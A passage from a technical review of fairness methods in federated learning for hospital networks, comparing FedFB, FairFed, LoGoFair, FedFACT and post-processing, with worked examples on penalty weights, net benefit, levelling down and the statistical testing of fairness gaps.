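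Even a perfect local penalty can therefore remove only the unique and masked parts. Hamman and Dutta expect redundant disparity to be common in practice because race is often correlated with location, so one hospital may treat mostly White patients and another mostly Black patients. They trained a model with FedAvg on the Adult census data, split between two sites. As the mix of men and women at the two sites diverged, the unique part shrank and the redundant and masked parts grew.

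They also calculate the highest accuracy that any model could reach under given limits on both disparities, using only the number of people in each combination of group, site and outcome. The limit on network-wide disparity accounts for most of the lost accuracy where redundant disparity dominates, and the local limit does where masked disparity dominates. These maximums are optimistic because the calculation ignores the features, and so allows for a model that predicts every outcome correctly. The calculation also defines disparity by demographic parity. Under equalised odds, a perfect model would satisfy both limits, so any conflict between them and accuracy comes from imperfect prediction.

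### What local training gives up

In *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021) ask how close locally fair training can come to fair training on pooled records. They consider sites that have equal amounts of data, a single numerical feature and the same relation between that feature and the outcome. At each site, the model must keep the demographic parity difference below a limit the site chooses.

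They prove that if group proportions differ between sites, then for some data distributions no choice of local limits brings the network-wide gap to zero, although training on pooled data can. They note that this does not hold for all distributions.

Training separate fair models and averaging their predictions can be worse still. In one example, two sites have the same mix of groups, but the feature varies far more at one than at the other. Whatever local limits the sites choose, the averaged predictions have a network-wide gap of at least about 0.21.

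Their own method, FedFB, collects sums from all sites and uses them to adjust the training weight of each combination of group and outcome. The table shows accuracy in percent and the network-wide gap, which they define as the largest distance between any group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

| | Artificial data: accuracy | Gap | Adult: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Gap |
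|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.6 | 0.406 | 82.9 | 0.153 | 65.5 | 0.167 |
| Locally fair training with FedAvg | 82.3 | 0.305 | 80.1 | 0.123 | 59.5 | 0.059 |
| FedFB | 72.5 | 0.051 | 80.4 | 0.028 | 60.6 | 0.086 |
| Fair training on pooled data | 72.6 | 0.028 | 81.4 | 0.010 | 61.6 | 0.036 |

Local training left most of the gap on the artificial data and on Adult, but on COMPAS it closed more of it than FedFB did. The theory also ranks separately trained models last, but on Adult they reached 82.5% accuracy with a gap of 0.034, better than locally fair training with FedAvg. The proofs therefore show what can go wrong, and a network would have to measure its own gaps to find out whether it does.

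### FairFed: giving some hospitals more weight

FairFed, by Ezzeldin and colleagues, leaves local training to the hospitals and changes how the server averages their models. Each hospital may use any local method to reduce its own gap. In every round, the server compares each hospital's gap $F_k$ with the network-wide gap $F$ and adjusts the hospital's weight $\omega_k$:

$$\Delta_k = |F - F_k|, \qquad \omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})$$

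Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of the differences, and $\beta$ sets how strongly fairness affects the weights. The server then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a hospital has no patients in one of the groups, its gap is undefined, so the difference between its accuracy and the network's replaces $\Delta_k$.

Suppose three hospitals start with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the network-wide gap is −0.10.

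| | Local gap | Difference from network | Old weight | New weight with $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Hospital B | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Hospital C | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The rule gives more weight to hospitals whose gap is similar to the network's, even if other hospitals are fairer. Hospital A therefore gains more weight than hospital B, although A's gap is larger. Ezzeldin and colleagues reason that local corrections at such hospitals will move the shared model towards fairness across the whole network.

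Hospital C loses half its weight in a single round. If the gaps stayed the same, it would have no influence after the next round. This is a concern because gaps measured on few patients vary a lot by chance, so a small hospital will often appear to differ from the network even when it doesn't.

FairFed also doesn't help in the college example. Both local gaps are zero, so each differs from the network-wide gap by the same amount, 0.48, and FairFed leaves the weights unchanged.

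In Ezzeldin and colleagues' tests, FairFed helped most when sites differed. When men and women in the Adult data were spread very unevenly across sites, FairFed reduced the gap between their true positive rates from 0.174 to 0.017, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. The best purely local method left a gap of 0.052. When the sites were nearly identical, local methods did about as well as FairFed.

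They also used two datasets with natural sites. The first contains census records of 1.66 million people, divided into the 50 American states and Puerto Rico, and is used to predict income. Local reweighting slightly widened the racial gap, from 0.062 to 0.066, while FairFed reduced it to 0.050. The second comes from wearable sensors on nursing staff at a Los Angeles hospital, with day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants as three sites. FairFed cut the gap between men and women from 0.199 to 0.004 in predicting who was more stressed than usual. But the model's accuracy was only 55.6%, compared with about 53% for always guessing the more common answer, so it had little accuracy to lose by being made fairer.

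FairFed did less well in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In their most uneven division of Adult, its accuracy averaged 67.9%, compared with 80.0% for FedGFT, and varied widely between runs. Its gaps were also about twice as large as FedGFT's. On COMPAS, FairFed increased the gap in true positive rates from 3.9 to 9.0 points, and on CelebA it had almost no effect.

### LoGoFair and FedFACT: limiting both gaps

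A network can also set one limit for the network-wide gap and another for each hospital's gap, then look for the most accurate model within them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, do this after training by changing the thresholds at which a predicted probability counts as positive. For demographic parity, their general rule reduces to

$$t_{a,k} = \frac{1}{2} + a\left(\frac{\lambda}{2p_a} + \frac{\mu_k}{2p_{a,k}}\right)$$

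where $t_{a,k}$ is the threshold for group $a$ at hospital $k$, and $a$ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The share of the network's patients in group $a$ is $p_a$, and the share who are in that group and at hospital $k$ is $p_{a,k}$.

Every hospital uses the same $\lambda$, which controls the network-wide gap. If the groups are equally large and $\lambda = 0.05$, the thresholds are 0.55 for one group and 0.45 for the other at every hospital. Each hospital then uses its own $\mu_k$ to correct any remaining local gap. Because $p_{a,k}$ is in the denominator, this local correction moves the threshold more for the group with fewer patients at that hospital. To find $\lambda$ and the $\mu_k$, each hospital computes its best $\mu_k$ for the current $\lambda$ and reports which direction $\lambda$ should move. The server then combines the reports.

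*FedFACT* extends this to predictions with more than two classes and adds a version that works during training. That version increases the weight on errors that widen a gap, separately for each group and hospital, and each hospital combines the shared model with one of its own. It can make predictions without knowing a patient's group, but LoGoFair and FedFACT's after-training version need that information, so a hospital using either would have to apply different thresholds to women and men.

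Both papers report results on Adult with five simulated sites and limits of 0.01 on the demographic parity difference. The FedFACT rows are for the version used during training. The data is divided differently in each paper, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| | Accuracy (%) | Network-wide gap | Largest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGoFair paper: FedAvg | 83.8 | 0.176 | 0.192 |
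| LoGoFair, network-wide limit only | 82.2 | 0.018 | 0.089 |
| LoGoFair, local limits only | 82.5 | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| LoGoFair, both | 82.1 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| FedFACT paper: FedAvg | 85.3 | 0.160 | 0.236 |
| FedFACT, network-wide limit only | 82.1 | 0.012 | 0.096 |
| FedFACT, local limits only | 81.2 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| FedFACT, both | 81.2 | 0.006 | 0.024 |

In both LoGoFair and FedFACT, a network-wide limit alone left at least one site with a gap of about 0.09. Adding local limits roughly halved that gap in LoGoFair and cut it by three quarters in FedFACT, and lowered accuracy by at most one point. Most of the accuracy loss comes from requiring fairness at all, and requiring it at both levels adds little.

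Reducing the gap lowered accuracy more on COMPAS. With two sites that differed in how race related to reoffending, FedFACT's after-training version reduced the network-wide gap from 0.25 to 0.04, but accuracy fell from 69.1% to 64.4%. With the training version, accuracy fell by almost eight points.

The models also exceeded their limits on new data, especially the local limits. Even with both limits set to zero, LoGoFair's largest local gap on Adult was 0.044. *FedFACT* attributes such violations to limited samples, and hospitals with few patients from one group should expect larger ones. None of these datasets came from hospitals.

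### Letting each hospital correct the model itself

Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, drop the aim of reducing disparity across the network. The sites train a shared model with ordinary FedAvg, and each then corrects its own copy for fairness. The sites don't have to agree on a fairness measure, a sensitive attribute or an acceptable loss of accuracy, and no information about patients' groups leaves the site.

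They test two kinds of correction. The first, from Hardt and colleagues, changes some of the model's predictions at random, with a probability that depends on the patient's group and the original prediction. The site chooses the probabilities that satisfy equalised odds with the fewest errors. The second retrains the last layer of a neural network with a fairness term in the loss.

Two of the four datasets are medical. One has 15,766 heart recordings (ECGs), which the model classifies as normal or abnormal, and the two groups are patients over 60 and younger patients. The other has 73,669 chest X-rays, in which the model detects fluid around the lungs, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table shows results for four simulated sites under the most uneven division of the data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases,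 so guessing scores 50%. The gap is the average of the sites' equalised odds differences, weighted by site size.

| | ECG: balanced accuracy (%) | Gap | X-ray: balanced accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.0 | 0.342 | 84.6 | 0.061 |
| FairFed | 78.0 | 0.308 | 84.0 | 0.031 |
| Random changes to predictions | 68.4 | 0.044 | 84.4 | 0.039 |
| Retrained last layer | 80.3 | 0.299 | 85.0 | 0.037 |

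In their summary, Zhou and Goel claim large fairness gains with "minimal accuracy loss or even accuracy gain". The X-ray results fit that description, although FairFed reduced the average gap further. The ECG results don't fit it, because random changes almost removed the gap but lowered accuracy by over ten points, more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing, while retraining the last layer improved accuracy but left most of the gap.

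The ECG gap is hard to remove because age is strongly related to the outcome: 77% of the older patients had an abnormal recording, compared with 44% of the younger ones. Random changes can also give different results to two patients of the same age group with identical recordings, which would be hard to defend in a clinic. Zhou and Goel caution that whether such a correction is appropriate depends on the use. Detecting an abnormal heart rhythm, for example, is a different use from rationing a scarce treatment.

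They measured only local gaps, so the effect on the network-wide gap is unknown. In the college example, their method would have nothing to correct. It also needs enough patients in each combination of group and outcome at every site. They left out the most uneven division of COMPAS they considered because some sites had at most one person in one of these combinations, so they could not measure fairness there.

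### Which gap should count

One argument for local fairness is that a patient meets the model at one hospital. If the model misses a woman's illness there, its bias in favour of women at another hospital does not help her. *FedFACT* adds that hospitals use the model locally and may have legal duties of their own. A hospital can also act on a local gap without waiting for anyone else.

A regional health service or public insurer has reason to consider the network-wide gap because it is responsible for all the patients. If the model misses more Black patients because they mostly attend hospitals where it works poorly, treating groups equally within each hospital does not close that gap. In the United States, part of the racial disparity in hospital outcomes comes from differences between hospitals. Network-wide gaps are also easier to measure because they draw on more patients.

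However, a network-wide penalty can be a poor remedy for a gap that comes from differences between hospitals. In the earlier example, the model catches 60% of patients with the outcome at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. Across the network, it catches 62% of women with the outcome and 78% of men. Suppose the penalty closes the gap between women and men by raising women's rates by 8 points and lowering men's by 8 points at both hospitals.

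| True positive rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, before | 60% | 60% |
| Hospital B, before | 80% | 80% |
| Network, before | 62% | 78% |
| Hospital A, after | 68% | 52% |
| Hospital B, after | 88% | 72% |
| Network, after | 70% | 70% |

The network-wide gap is gone, but each hospital now has a gap of 16 points. The model already performed worse at hospital A, and men there are now worse off than anyone was before.

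Bringing hospital A up to 80% for everyone would close the network-wide gap without creating local ones. Lowering the threshold there would do this quickly, but it would also cause more false alarms. If women without the outcome also go mostly to hospital A, the gap between women and men would reappear in the network's false positive rate. Better data from hospital A or a version of the model adapted to its patients would avoid this.

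Before choosing a penalty, a network should therefore calculate both sums in the formula for $G$, along with the local gaps. If most hospitals have gaps in the same direction, a network-wide penalty is the better choice, because it uses all the data and will usually narrow the local gaps too. If different hospitals have gaps in opposite directions, local limits are better, because a network-wide penalty would not reduce those gaps. If nearly all of the gap comes from groups attending different hospitals, the network should first improve the model's performance at the hospitals where it does worst.

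## Setting the penalty weight and counting the cost in accuracy

Once the hospitals decide whose gap to reduce, they have to set the penalty weight $\lambda$. A value that works in one network may do almost nothing in another, because the size of the penalty depends on its formula and on the data. The usual approach is to train models at many values of $\lambda$ and compare them.

### What happens to the model as the weight rises

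At $\lambda = 0$, training minimises prediction error alone. The effect of raising $\lambda$ is easiest to calculate for logistic regression with the squared group penalty, $(v \cdot w)^2$. Let $g = v \cdot w$ be the weighted gap in mean score, and $g_0$ its value at $\lambda = 0$. Near its lowest point, the prediction loss is roughly a parabola, which gives

$$g(\lambda) \approx \frac{g_0}{1 + 2c\lambda}, \qquad \text{added prediction loss} \approx \frac{g_0^2}{2c}\left(1 - \frac{g(\lambda)}{g_0}\right)^2$$

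The number $c = v^\top H^{-1} v$, where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is large when the model can change the gap without fitting the data much worse. With $g_0 = 0.50$ and $c = 0.5$, the figures are:

| $\lambda$ | Gap left | Added loss, as a share of the loss from closing the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 64% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 81% |
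| 99 | 0.005 | 98% |

The first half of the gap is cheap to close, and the second half costs three times as much.

If the software leaves out the square, the gap is instead about $g_0 - c\lambda$. In the example, it reaches zero at $\lambda = 1$ and −0.50 at $\lambda = 2$. A plot of the signed gap against $\lambda$ shows which version the software uses.

By this calculation, the added loss levels off once the gap has closed. Yet Berk and colleagues' models converged to a constant prediction on all six datasets. A likely reason is the ridge weight $\gamma$, which sets how strongly training keeps the parameters small. For each $\lambda$, they chose the $\gamma$ that gave the lowest sum of prediction loss and weighted penalty on held-out data, and the chosen $\gamma$ rose with $\lambda$. Even if training has closed the gap, chance differences leave some gap in held-out data, and a large $\lambda$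 gives that gap more weight. Shrinking every parameter is a simple way to reduce it.

Shrinking the parameters can also make a model look fairer than it is. Halving all of them except the intercept halves every score difference and cuts the squared penalty to a quarter. But the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC and the ranking of women against men do not change.

### Drawing the curve and pricing fairness

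To draw the curve of accuracy against fairness, a hospital network trains one model for each of about ten values of $\lambda$, spaced by roughly equal ratios (0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on). It plots each model's prediction error and fairness gap on held-out patients, then drops any model that another model beats on both measures. The remaining points form the efficient frontier, also called the Pareto front.

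Berk and colleagues found very different tradeoffs between fairness and accuracy across six datasets. With the individual penalty, accuracy fell at a roughly constant rate as fairness improved on four of them. On the other two, COMPAS and a set of Taiwanese credit card records, the penalty fell with almost no loss of accuracy up to a point, after which the loss rose sharply.

Their price of fairness puts these curves on a common scale. Let $w^*$ be the model without a penalty, $\ell$ the mean squared error and $f$ the fairness penalty. For a target $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

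$$\text{PoF}(\alpha) = \frac{\min_w \ell(w) \;\text{ subject to }\; f(w) \le \alpha f(w^*)}{\ell(w^*)}$$

If the model trained without a penalty has an error of 0.070, and the best model with a quarter of that model's penalty value has an error of 0.077, then PoF(0.25) = 0.077/0.070 = 1.10. The group penalty is the square of the gap, so a quarter of the penalty value means half the gap.

Berk and colleagues plot the loss in accuracy for each dataset as the fairness target tightens. The loss rose only mildly on COMPAS and on a set of prison sentencing records, even for strict targets. It rose steadily on data about crime in American communities and about law students taking the bar exam. Fitting a separate model for each group barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on most datasets.

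When the outcome is rare, a fairness penalty can remove much of a model's benefit even if the ratio of its error with the penalty to its error without it is close to 1. In the *FairFML* data, predicting the overall rate of good outcomes, 10.7%, for every patient gives a squared error of about 0.095. If a useful model has an error of 0.070 without the penalty, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.36, the value for that constant prediction. A ratio of 1.10 would then mean losing more than a quarter of the model's improvement over the constant prediction.

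### How FairFML chooses the two weights

Li and colleagues start with a search at each hospital:

1. The hospital trains a model on its own records with $\lambda = 0$ and notes the accuracy.
2. It raises $\lambda$ in fixed steps, retraining each time, until accuracy falls below 0.995 times the starting value. The steps in *FairFML* were 5.
3. The network turns the hospitals' stopping values into a range and picks equally spaced values of $\lambda$ within it.
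4. For each of these, it runs federated training with ten values of $\gamma$ between 0.0001 and 0.1. The user picks the one with the best balance of performance and fairness, then repeats the search with ten values close to it.

This takes 20 federated training runs for every value of $\lambda$.

The paper is inconsistent about the third step. Li and colleagues use the largest $\lambda$ across the hospitals to define the range in the main text, but select the smallest in the supplement. Suppose three hospitals stop at 5, 15 and 40. With the largest, the network may train at 40, eight times the value at which the first hospital had already lost too much accuracy. Using the smallest protects that hospital but also limits the penalty at the other two, where a higher $\lambda$ would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

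The least tolerant hospital may be a small one. With 322 test patients and 90% accuracy, two more errors are enough to end the search. A sensible compromise is to use the maximum only to decide how far to draw the curves, and to check each hospital's curve before choosing a penalty weight.

The hospitals' search went up in steps of 5, so it never tested the final values of 1 to 3. In two of the eight configurations, the chosen $\gamma$ was at the end of its second search range, so a better value may lie outside it. The user also chooses $\gamma$ partly for fairness, so some of the improvement may come from shrinkage rather than the penalty. Running the same search for $\gamma$ at $\lambda = 0$ would show how much.

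### Why accuracy is a poor stopping rule for a rare outcome

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that for a cancer affecting fewer than 1% of people, a model that never predicts cancer is over 99% accurate. The problem is milder in the cardiac arrest data, where a model that never predicts a good outcome is 89.3% accurate.

A starting model that is 91% accurate beats this empty model by only 1.7 percentage points, and the 0.5% rule lets the penalty remove more than a quarter of that advantage. If the starting model is less than about 89.8% accurate, the empty model itself would satisfy the rule.

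The rule can fail completely at a lower threshold. Suppose 107 of 1,000 patients have a good outcome, and clinicians act on a predicted chance of 10% or more. A model that flags 91 of the 107 and 179 of the other 893 is useful, but its accuracy is only 80.5%. Flagging nobody would raise accuracy to 89.3%, so the search would not stop.

Net benefit is a better measure because it takes the threshold into account. At a threshold $t$, with $TP$ true positives and $FP$ false positives among $n$ patients,

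$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Clinicians who act at a 10% chance accept up to nine false positives for each true positive, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. The model's net benefit is 0.091 − 0.179/9 = 0.071, compared with 0 for flagging nobody and 0.008 for flagging everyone.

*Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on a smooth version of net benefit instead of the usual prediction loss. A hospital network can keep the usual loss and still use net benefit to decide when $\lambda$ is too high.

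### Who pays when a gap closes

Suppose a model catches 60% of the women with an outcome and 80% of the men. Training could bring both groups to 80%, both to 70%, or both to 55%. The pairwise penalty is the same in all three cases because it depends only on differences between scores, and the gap is zero in each. But at 70% the men are worse off than before, and at 55% both groups are.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" for making a better-off group worse off when this isn't needed for anyone else to gain. They trace it to developers choosing the most accurate model among those that satisfy parity. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Closing the gap by raising only the worse-off group means changing predictions the model is surer of, which loses more accuracy. If the accuracy lost in each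 group grows with the square of the change, moving two equally large groups by 10 points each loses half as much as moving one group by 20.

To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness packages, with slight changes to one of them. Fairlearn, run on the Adult census data, and IBM's AI Fairness 360, run on German credit records, both closed gaps by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They add that this doesn't show in the usual reports, which give the difference between the groups but not each group's rate.

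Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum true positive rate of 75%, the women in the example would go from 60% to 75% and the men would stay at 80%. On the Adult dataset, a minimum rate of positive predictions raised the women's rate to the men's without lowering the men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, and the curves come from training data, so the result could hold less well for new people. The method adjusts each group's scores separately, which requires knowing each patient's group, and it produces more false positives that somebody has to follow up.

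Some egalitarians defend levelling down because they value equality for its own sake. Others accept a loss for the advantaged group when a good is scarce and that group has had an unfair hold on it. Mittelstadt and colleagues reject the scarcity argument for cancer screening because finding a man's tumour doesn't make it harder to find a woman's. They do suggest that developers could use levelling down tactically, by holding back performance for the advantaged group so that nobody can deploy the model until it works for everyone.

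That is true of the prediction but not always of the care that follows. If a hospital can do only 100 scans a week, flagging more women means scanning fewer men. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after the model is introduced and trying to raise the lowest. When capacity is limited, the hospital can plot the total net benefit against that of the worst-off group and choose thresholds from the efficient frontier. Net benefit also accounts for false alarms, which often fall along with the true positive rate, so a group whose true positive rate falls is not always worse off.

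### What fairness penalties did to clinical models trained on pooled data

A research group at Stanford has tested fairness terms on large sets of pooled patient records, so its results show how much these terms reduce accuracy without the complications of federated training. In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease in 250,509 patients, of whom 1.35% had an event. They trained a second network to predict a patient's group from the risk score and the outcome, and penalised the first network when the second predicted well. This makes the groups' score distributions more similar among patients with the same outcome.

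Correcting for race lowered the overall AUROC from 0.773 to 0.742, correcting for gender lowered it to 0.743, and correcting for age lowered it to 0.694. The drop was largest for age, probably because age is a real risk factor. Event rates rose from 0.6% in the youngest group to 4% in the oldest. The table shows AUROC within some of the groups after correction for the attribute that defines each group.

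| | Standard model | With the fairness term |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.785 | 0.740 |
| White patients | 0.768 | 0.744 |
| Asian patients | 0.726 | 0.704 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| Women | 0.768 | 0.749 |
| Men | 0.769 | 0.731 |
| Aged 40 to 55 | 0.726 | 0.689 |
| Aged 75 and over | 0.679 | 0.662 |

Most groups lost accuracy, and Black patients lost more than White patients. At the guideline threshold for prescribing statins, false negative rates became much more similar across racial groups, but false positive rates became less similar.

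Pfohl and colleagues also report that the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted risks) fell from 0.0143 to between 0.0136 and 0.0138, which they interpret as better calibration. However, giving every patient the average risk of 1.35% would score about 0.0133, better than any of the four models. The improvement may only mean that the predictions moved closer to a constant.

The selection rule probably contributed to the losses, because choosing the fairest model above an accuracy floor tends to lower accuracy as far as the floor allows. The rule was to choose the model with the most similar score distributions among those with a validation AUROC above 0.7. The age-corrected model then had an AUROC of 0.694 on the test data.

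In a larger study, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested penalties more like the pairwise one. They used three databases, with 26,170, 198,644 and about 8 million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission. The sensitive attribute was race, sex or age. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, they tried six penalties at ten values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10. One of the six closely resembles the hybrid penalty, but compares each group's mean prediction with the overall mean.

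Penalties that compared patients with the same outcome lowered performance for every group, with few exceptions, and the drop grew with $\lambda$. Calibration within groups also generally worsened. In one case, a penalty meant to equalise predictions for women and men who were later readmitted increased the difference from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at $\lambda = 10$.

Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects. One raised the AUROC for predicting readmission among Black patients, the group with the worst predictions, from 0.66 to 0.69 at $\lambda = 3.6$, but such gains were unusual.

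The study may overstate the loss of accuracy. Pfohl and colleagues note that training with a fairness constraint instead of a penalty might give a better trade-off. They also kept the network settings that had worked best without a penalty, which favours the unpenalised model. They used neural networks with thousands of features, so a logistic regression with seven may lose less accuracy. Still, the results are mostly consistent across many clinical tasks, so a hospital network should expect a strong penalty to reduce accuracy somewhat for every group.

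Training for the worst-off group avoids rewarding equality for its own sake, but it has not worked much better. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, balanced sampling and methods that maximise the worst group's performance. Across five prediction tasks, ordinary training on all the data was about as good or better for every group, with few exceptions, one being that balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients when predicting death in hospital. They conclude that further gains may require more data or less noisy data.

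*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also examines the decisions that follow from a prediction. It advises against adding fairness terms to training because they typically improve neither performance nor net benefit, and recommends choosing thresholds carefully after ordinary training instead. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, notes that few papers on such methods give such a clear recommendation. The advice is most convincing when hospitals record the outcome equally well for all groups and clinicians can choose the threshold.

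### What to plot before fixing the weight

A network that still wants a penalty should plot these against $\lambda$, using patients kept out of training:

- Each group's true and false positive rates at the threshold clinicians will use, so that a closing gap shows who moved.
- Each group's AUROC and calibration.
- Each group's net benefit, with a horizontal line at its value for $\lambda = 0$.
- The same curves for each hospital that has enough patients.
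- The spread of the scores, and the gap at $\lambda = 0$ for the same values of $\gamma$, to separate the effect of the penalty from shrinkage.

Before they see the curves, the hospitals should agree on a minimum net benefit for each group, close to that group's net benefit at $\lambda = 0$. They can then choose the model with the smallest gap among those that meet every minimum. If only the model at $\lambda = 0$ meets them all, the hospitals are better off adjusting thresholds or collecting better data.

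## Checking whether a fairness gain is real

If a hospital network trains one model with the penalty and one without it, and the first has a smaller fairness gap, the improvement may still come from chance, from a change in how many patients the model flags, or from which hospitals supplied the test data. Sampling error is the first thing to check, because later tests mean little if the gap depends on a handful of patients.

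### How many patients the gap depends on

One of the simulated hospitals in *FairFML* had 1,484 patients, of whom 153 had a good outcome. Li and colleagues kept 30% of the data for testing, which gives about 445 test patients and 46 good outcomes. Suppose 15 of those 46 patients were women. If the true positive rate is about 0.7 for both sexes, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{15} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{31}} \approx 0.14$$

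A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.28 to either side of the measured gap. Most of the single-site improvements in the equalised odds difference that Li and colleagues report are smaller than 0.14. The gap in false positive rates is easier to measure, because about 400 of the test patients had a poor outcome. At a false positive rate of 0.2, the gap's standard error is about 0.04.

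A test needs about 330 women and 330 men with a good outcome to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.10 in true positive rates. At this hospital's outcome rate, that means about 6,400 test patients.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that changes with the size of the group. It uses the standard formula if there are at least 30 flagged and 30 unflagged people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it starts by treating all possible flagging rates as equally plausible, updates how plausible each one is using the observed counts, and draws many possible values of the gap between the two rates. If a model flags 10 of the 15 women and 22 of the 31 men, the measured gap is 0.04, and this second method gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.3.

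They also calculate when a group is too small to test at all. If a model flags 10% of all patients, a group with no flagged patients differs significantly only if it has at least 35 members.

### Why small samples exaggerate gaps

Most papers report the size of a gap without its sign, so chance errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. If the model in the example treated women and men exactly alike, the signed gap would average zero over many test samples, but its absolute value would average about 0.115. The equalised odds difference is the larger of two absolute gaps, so it would average about 0.12. A fair model would therefore usually look unfair at this hospital.

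The size of this bias also depends on the model. If retraining raises the true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.9 for both sexes, the average absolute gap falls from 0.115 to 0.075, although the model was fair before and after.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates that Fairlearn reports. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries were too high on average, and the overestimate grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

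Confidence intervals are usually calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws patients from the test set with replacement and recalculates the result. For measures of spread between groups, this can make the problem of sampling noise worse, because each draw adds a second layer of noise. In simulations with 100 groups, Lum and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value when the groups were equal, and contained it in only 10% to 15% of runs when the groups differed. Correcting for both layers of noise raised this to at least 93%.

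With two groups, a hospital can avoid the bias by calculating the interval for the signed gap. *Fairmetrics* (2025), an R package, provides bootstrap intervals for differences and ratios between groups.

### Comparing two models on the same patients

Two separate intervals are a poor way to compare models, because both models face the same easy and difficult patients. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

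1. Draw patients with replacement from the test set, separately for each combination of group and outcome, keeping the original numbers.
2. Calculate both models' signed gaps on the drawn patients, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for the change in the gap.

Here is an invented result for the 46 patients with a good outcome.

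| | Women flagged, of 15 | Men flagged, of 31 | Gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 9 | 24 | 0.17 |
| With the penalty | 11 | 23 | 0.01 |

Suppose the models disagree about only three patients: two women whom only the new model flags and one man whom only the old model flags. The standard error of the change in the gap would be about 0.20 if the hospital tested each model on different patients. Testing both models on the same patients lowers it to about 0.09, because patients on whom the models agree add nothing to the change. But about 4% of the draws still include none of the three patients, and the interval for the reduction runs from 0 to about 0.37. The data are therefore compatible with no improvement, even though the penalty seems to have removed almost the whole gap.

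The bootstrap treats both models as fixed. Retraining from another random starting point, or with a different split of training and test patients, could give different models and a different gap. The network should therefore repeat the training several times and report how much the change varies.

### Whether the model just flags fewer patients

The demographic parity difference shrinks automatically when a model flags fewer patients. If $h$ is the higher of the two groups' flag rates and $\rho$ is the lower rate divided by the higher, then

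$$\text{demographic parity difference} = h\,(1-\rho)$$

Suppose a paper reports that the difference fell from 0.10 to 0.05, while the ratio stayed at 0.60. The formula gives flag rates of 25% and 15% before the change, and 12.5% and 7.5% after it. The model now flags half as many patients in each group, but a patient in the second group is still 60% as likely to be flagged as a patient in the first. Readers can recover the flag rates this way from any paper that reports both the difference and the ratio for two groups.

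The ratio also depends on the threshold, which is the only thing that changes in the next table. Women's and men's scores both follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the women's mean is 0.3 lower.

| Threshold, above the men's mean | Men flagged | Women flagged | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.118 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.062 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.012 | 0.47 |

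Raising the threshold makes the model look much fairer when groups are compared by the difference between their rates, but less fair when they are compared by the ratio. A larger ridge weight can have a similar effect when the outcome is rare, because shrinkage leaves fewer patients above a threshold of 50%.

To rule this out, the network can choose a separate threshold for each model so that both flag the same share of all patients, say 20%, and then compare the gaps. The hospitals can find these thresholds by sending counts of scores in narrow intervals. Flagging a fixed share also suits services with a fixed number of beds or scans.

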